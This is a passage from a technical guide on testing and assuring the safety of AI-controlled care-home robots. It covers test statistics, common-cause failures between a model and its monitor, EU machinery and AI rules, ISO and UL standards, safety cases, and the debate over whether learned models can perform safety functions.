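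Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the fault occurs. If each robot loses its link above someone's lap once a week, that rate means one unprotected failure per robot about every two years, or about every ten weeks in a home with ten robots.

The formula also requires independent trials. In one of Joy's tests, all five runs at each setting ended with the block in exactly the same place because nothing in the simulation varied, so they count as only one trial. Disconnecting the same link 300 times with the same cup on the same table has a similar weakness.

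The bound applies only to the conditions tested, not to a new gripper, a wet floor or next month's version of the model. After a model update, testers should repeat at least the tests whose results depend on the model's output. They can keep the old brake test results if the robot's weight and speed haven't changed.

### When the monitor fails with the robot

Testing each part separately won't reveal a common-cause failure, such as the smeared lens described earlier that makes both a model and its checker fail.

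Suppose the model sends a dangerous chunk in 1% of tasks and a monitor misses 1% of those (illustrative figures). If the model's and monitor's failures are independent, a dangerous chunk gets through in one task out of 10,000. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous chunks come from a smeared lens that also blinds the monitor, which still misses 1% of the rest. The rate becomes 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one task in 900. A monitor that caught all the rest would only reduce it to one in 1,000, so giving the monitor its own camera would help more than improving the monitor.

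| What they share | What could disable both | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A smear or a frozen picture | Freeze the picture before it reaches either of them |
| Power supply | A voltage dip when the arm lifts a load | Lower the voltage during a lift |
| Model | The same mistake about a glass door | Show both of them scenes missing from the training data |
| Clock | A jump that makes old commands look new | Shift the clock by two seconds |

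Failure detectors that read a VLA model's internal signals depend on the same camera and model they monitor. They can still detect that a task is going badly, but designers shouldn't count them as independent protection.

Joint sensors, by contrast, don't depend on the camera. Suh and colleagues found that after a wrist camera went black with the gripper closed, GR00T dropped the object in 6.7% of attempts when it received the robot's joint and gripper readings, and in 42.7% when it didn't. But when the wrist picture was frozen from the start, π0.5 made more unintended contact when it received the readings than when it didn't. A model given independent information may not use it well. A monitor with a fixed rule for comparing the readings with the picture is easier to test.

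### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers several of these failures directly. It applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction postponed the date by six days, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until then, makers follow the older Machinery Directive. Three sections of the Regulation's Annex III are the most relevant here.

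Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires that hardware faults, logic faults and failed wireless connections not lead to hazardous situations. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. If software performs its safety functions, the machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

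Section 1.2.3 generally allows only a deliberate action on a control to start a machine or restart it after a stop. In automatic mode, the machine may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The care-home robot may therefore restart automatically in a clear corridor if its builders can show that this is safe. Releasing an emergency-stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

Section 1.2.6 covers the loss, return or fluctuation of power or a network connection. None of these may create a hazard or start the machine unexpectedly. The machine must still carry out a stop command it has already received, and nothing it holds may fall. A gripper that opens in a power cut and drops hot tea would break this rule.

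The Regulation sets no timeout, stopping distance or number of tests. Makers set these through their own risk assessment, and can use recognised technical standards to show that they comply. But many of those standards predate AI. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an EU expert group on machinery, records a review of about 670 standards, which will be restricted where they don't cover new requirements such as those on AI safety. A maker who follows an older standard may therefore still have to justify the AI parts separately.

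Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this, but doesn't specify what such a plan must contain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

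The same amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In principle, a machine maker will then avoid a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. For up to 18 months, though, a new robot may have to meet the general machinery rules but not the detailed AI requirements. The rules on lost connections and restarts apply throughout that period.

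### Robot standards and the safety case

Three technical standards add detail, though none of them settles whether the care-home robot is safe.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Reliable stops and other safety functions, and no hazardous movement when power fails or returns | Risks of the particular workplace; care homes are outside its scope |
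| ISO 13849, safety parts of control systems | A performance level for each safety function, from "a" to "e", according to the risk | Which safety functions the machine needs, and whether a model's output is sensible |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | A safety case, including evidence about faults and an independent assessment | The tests, the limits and the acceptable level of risk |

ISO 13849 also covers common-cause failure. Designers of systems with redundant parts score their precautions against it, such as separate wiring and different technologies, and need at least 65 points out of 100. Scoring encourages good practice, but the score doesn't measure the probability of a common-cause failure.

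A performance level corresponds to a range of failure rates. Level "d", which is common for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years for one robot, by the same arithmetic as for the clean record. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of components and from how the system detects their faults.

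A safety case combines such calculations with test results in a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. It supports each claim with evidence. One claim might be that losing the network link never leads to a scald. To support it, the builders must show that the watchdog detects the loss, that the retreat works without the network, and that the robot can hold the cup safely if something blocks the way back. The evidence would be tests with injected link failures, wiring diagrams, and tests with a blocked path. A good safety case also lists doubts, such as whether the robot stays safe if a resident grabs the cup during the retreat.

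This format makes gaps easier to find, but a well-written argument can still rest on a false assumption. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified safety function that stops a nuclear inspection robot near obstacles, but acknowledges that a full argument would also have to cover safe states, recovery and fault tolerance.

### Can a learned model carry a safety function?

Engineers disagree about whether a learned model can itself perform a safety function, such as stopping the robot when a person is within a metre. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, in a system protected by a conventional safety function, and as a tool for developing a safety function. The Simplex design described earlier fits the second use.

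A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same three uses. Its guidance will apply to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The series is unfinished, and Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

Supporters of learned safety functions argue that simple sensors miss some dangers. A lidar that scans 30 cm above the floor may miss a resident who has fallen, while a learned detector could recognise them in a camera image. It could also tell a curtain from a person and prevent needless stops. Large fleets strengthen the case because 1,000 robots could collect three million hours of operating data in about four months.

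Opponents reply that nobody can fully specify what a person looks like or list every situation in which the detector will fail. A neural network doesn't have a known failure rate as a relay does, and its mistakes aren't random. If it misses a resident under a patterned blanket once, it may miss that resident every time. Retraining can also change its behaviour in cases that worked before, so the three million hours may apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

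EU law allows safety functions that use machine learning, but an outside body must take part in the assessment if the function has self-evolving behaviour. The wording leaves it unclear whether this includes a model that its maker trains once and then freezes. Industry groups asked for a delay of at least 24 months in *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, but the July amendment didn't grant one.

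For now, the opponents have the better case wherever a conventional sensor can do the job. The care-home robot can still use a learned detector if the detector can only add braking and never cancel it. If it misses someone, that person is no less protected than they would be without it, as long as the builders don't raise the robot's speed because they trust the detector. Where only a learned detector can recognise the danger, the builders should first reduce the possible harm by lowering the speed, limiting the force or putting a lid on the cup. If the remaining risk is acceptable only when the detector works, the detector is performing a safety function and needs the evidence required for one.

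### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

- The grid of failures and activities, with a safe state and a reason in every cell.
- Test results for each fault, with pass conditions that carry a date before the tests.
- Logs showing that each fault arrived at the intended strength and moment.
- The slowest stop and the longest distance, from video or another source outside the robot.
- The number of independent trials, the failures among them, and the versions of hardware, software and model.
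- Needless stops per hour from normal service, and the number of calls that staff answered.
- A list of everything the monitor shares with the part it monitors, and a test for each item.
- The rules for restarting, with tests in which the link returns while someone is close to the robot.
- The open doubts in the safety case, and the changes that would require new tests.
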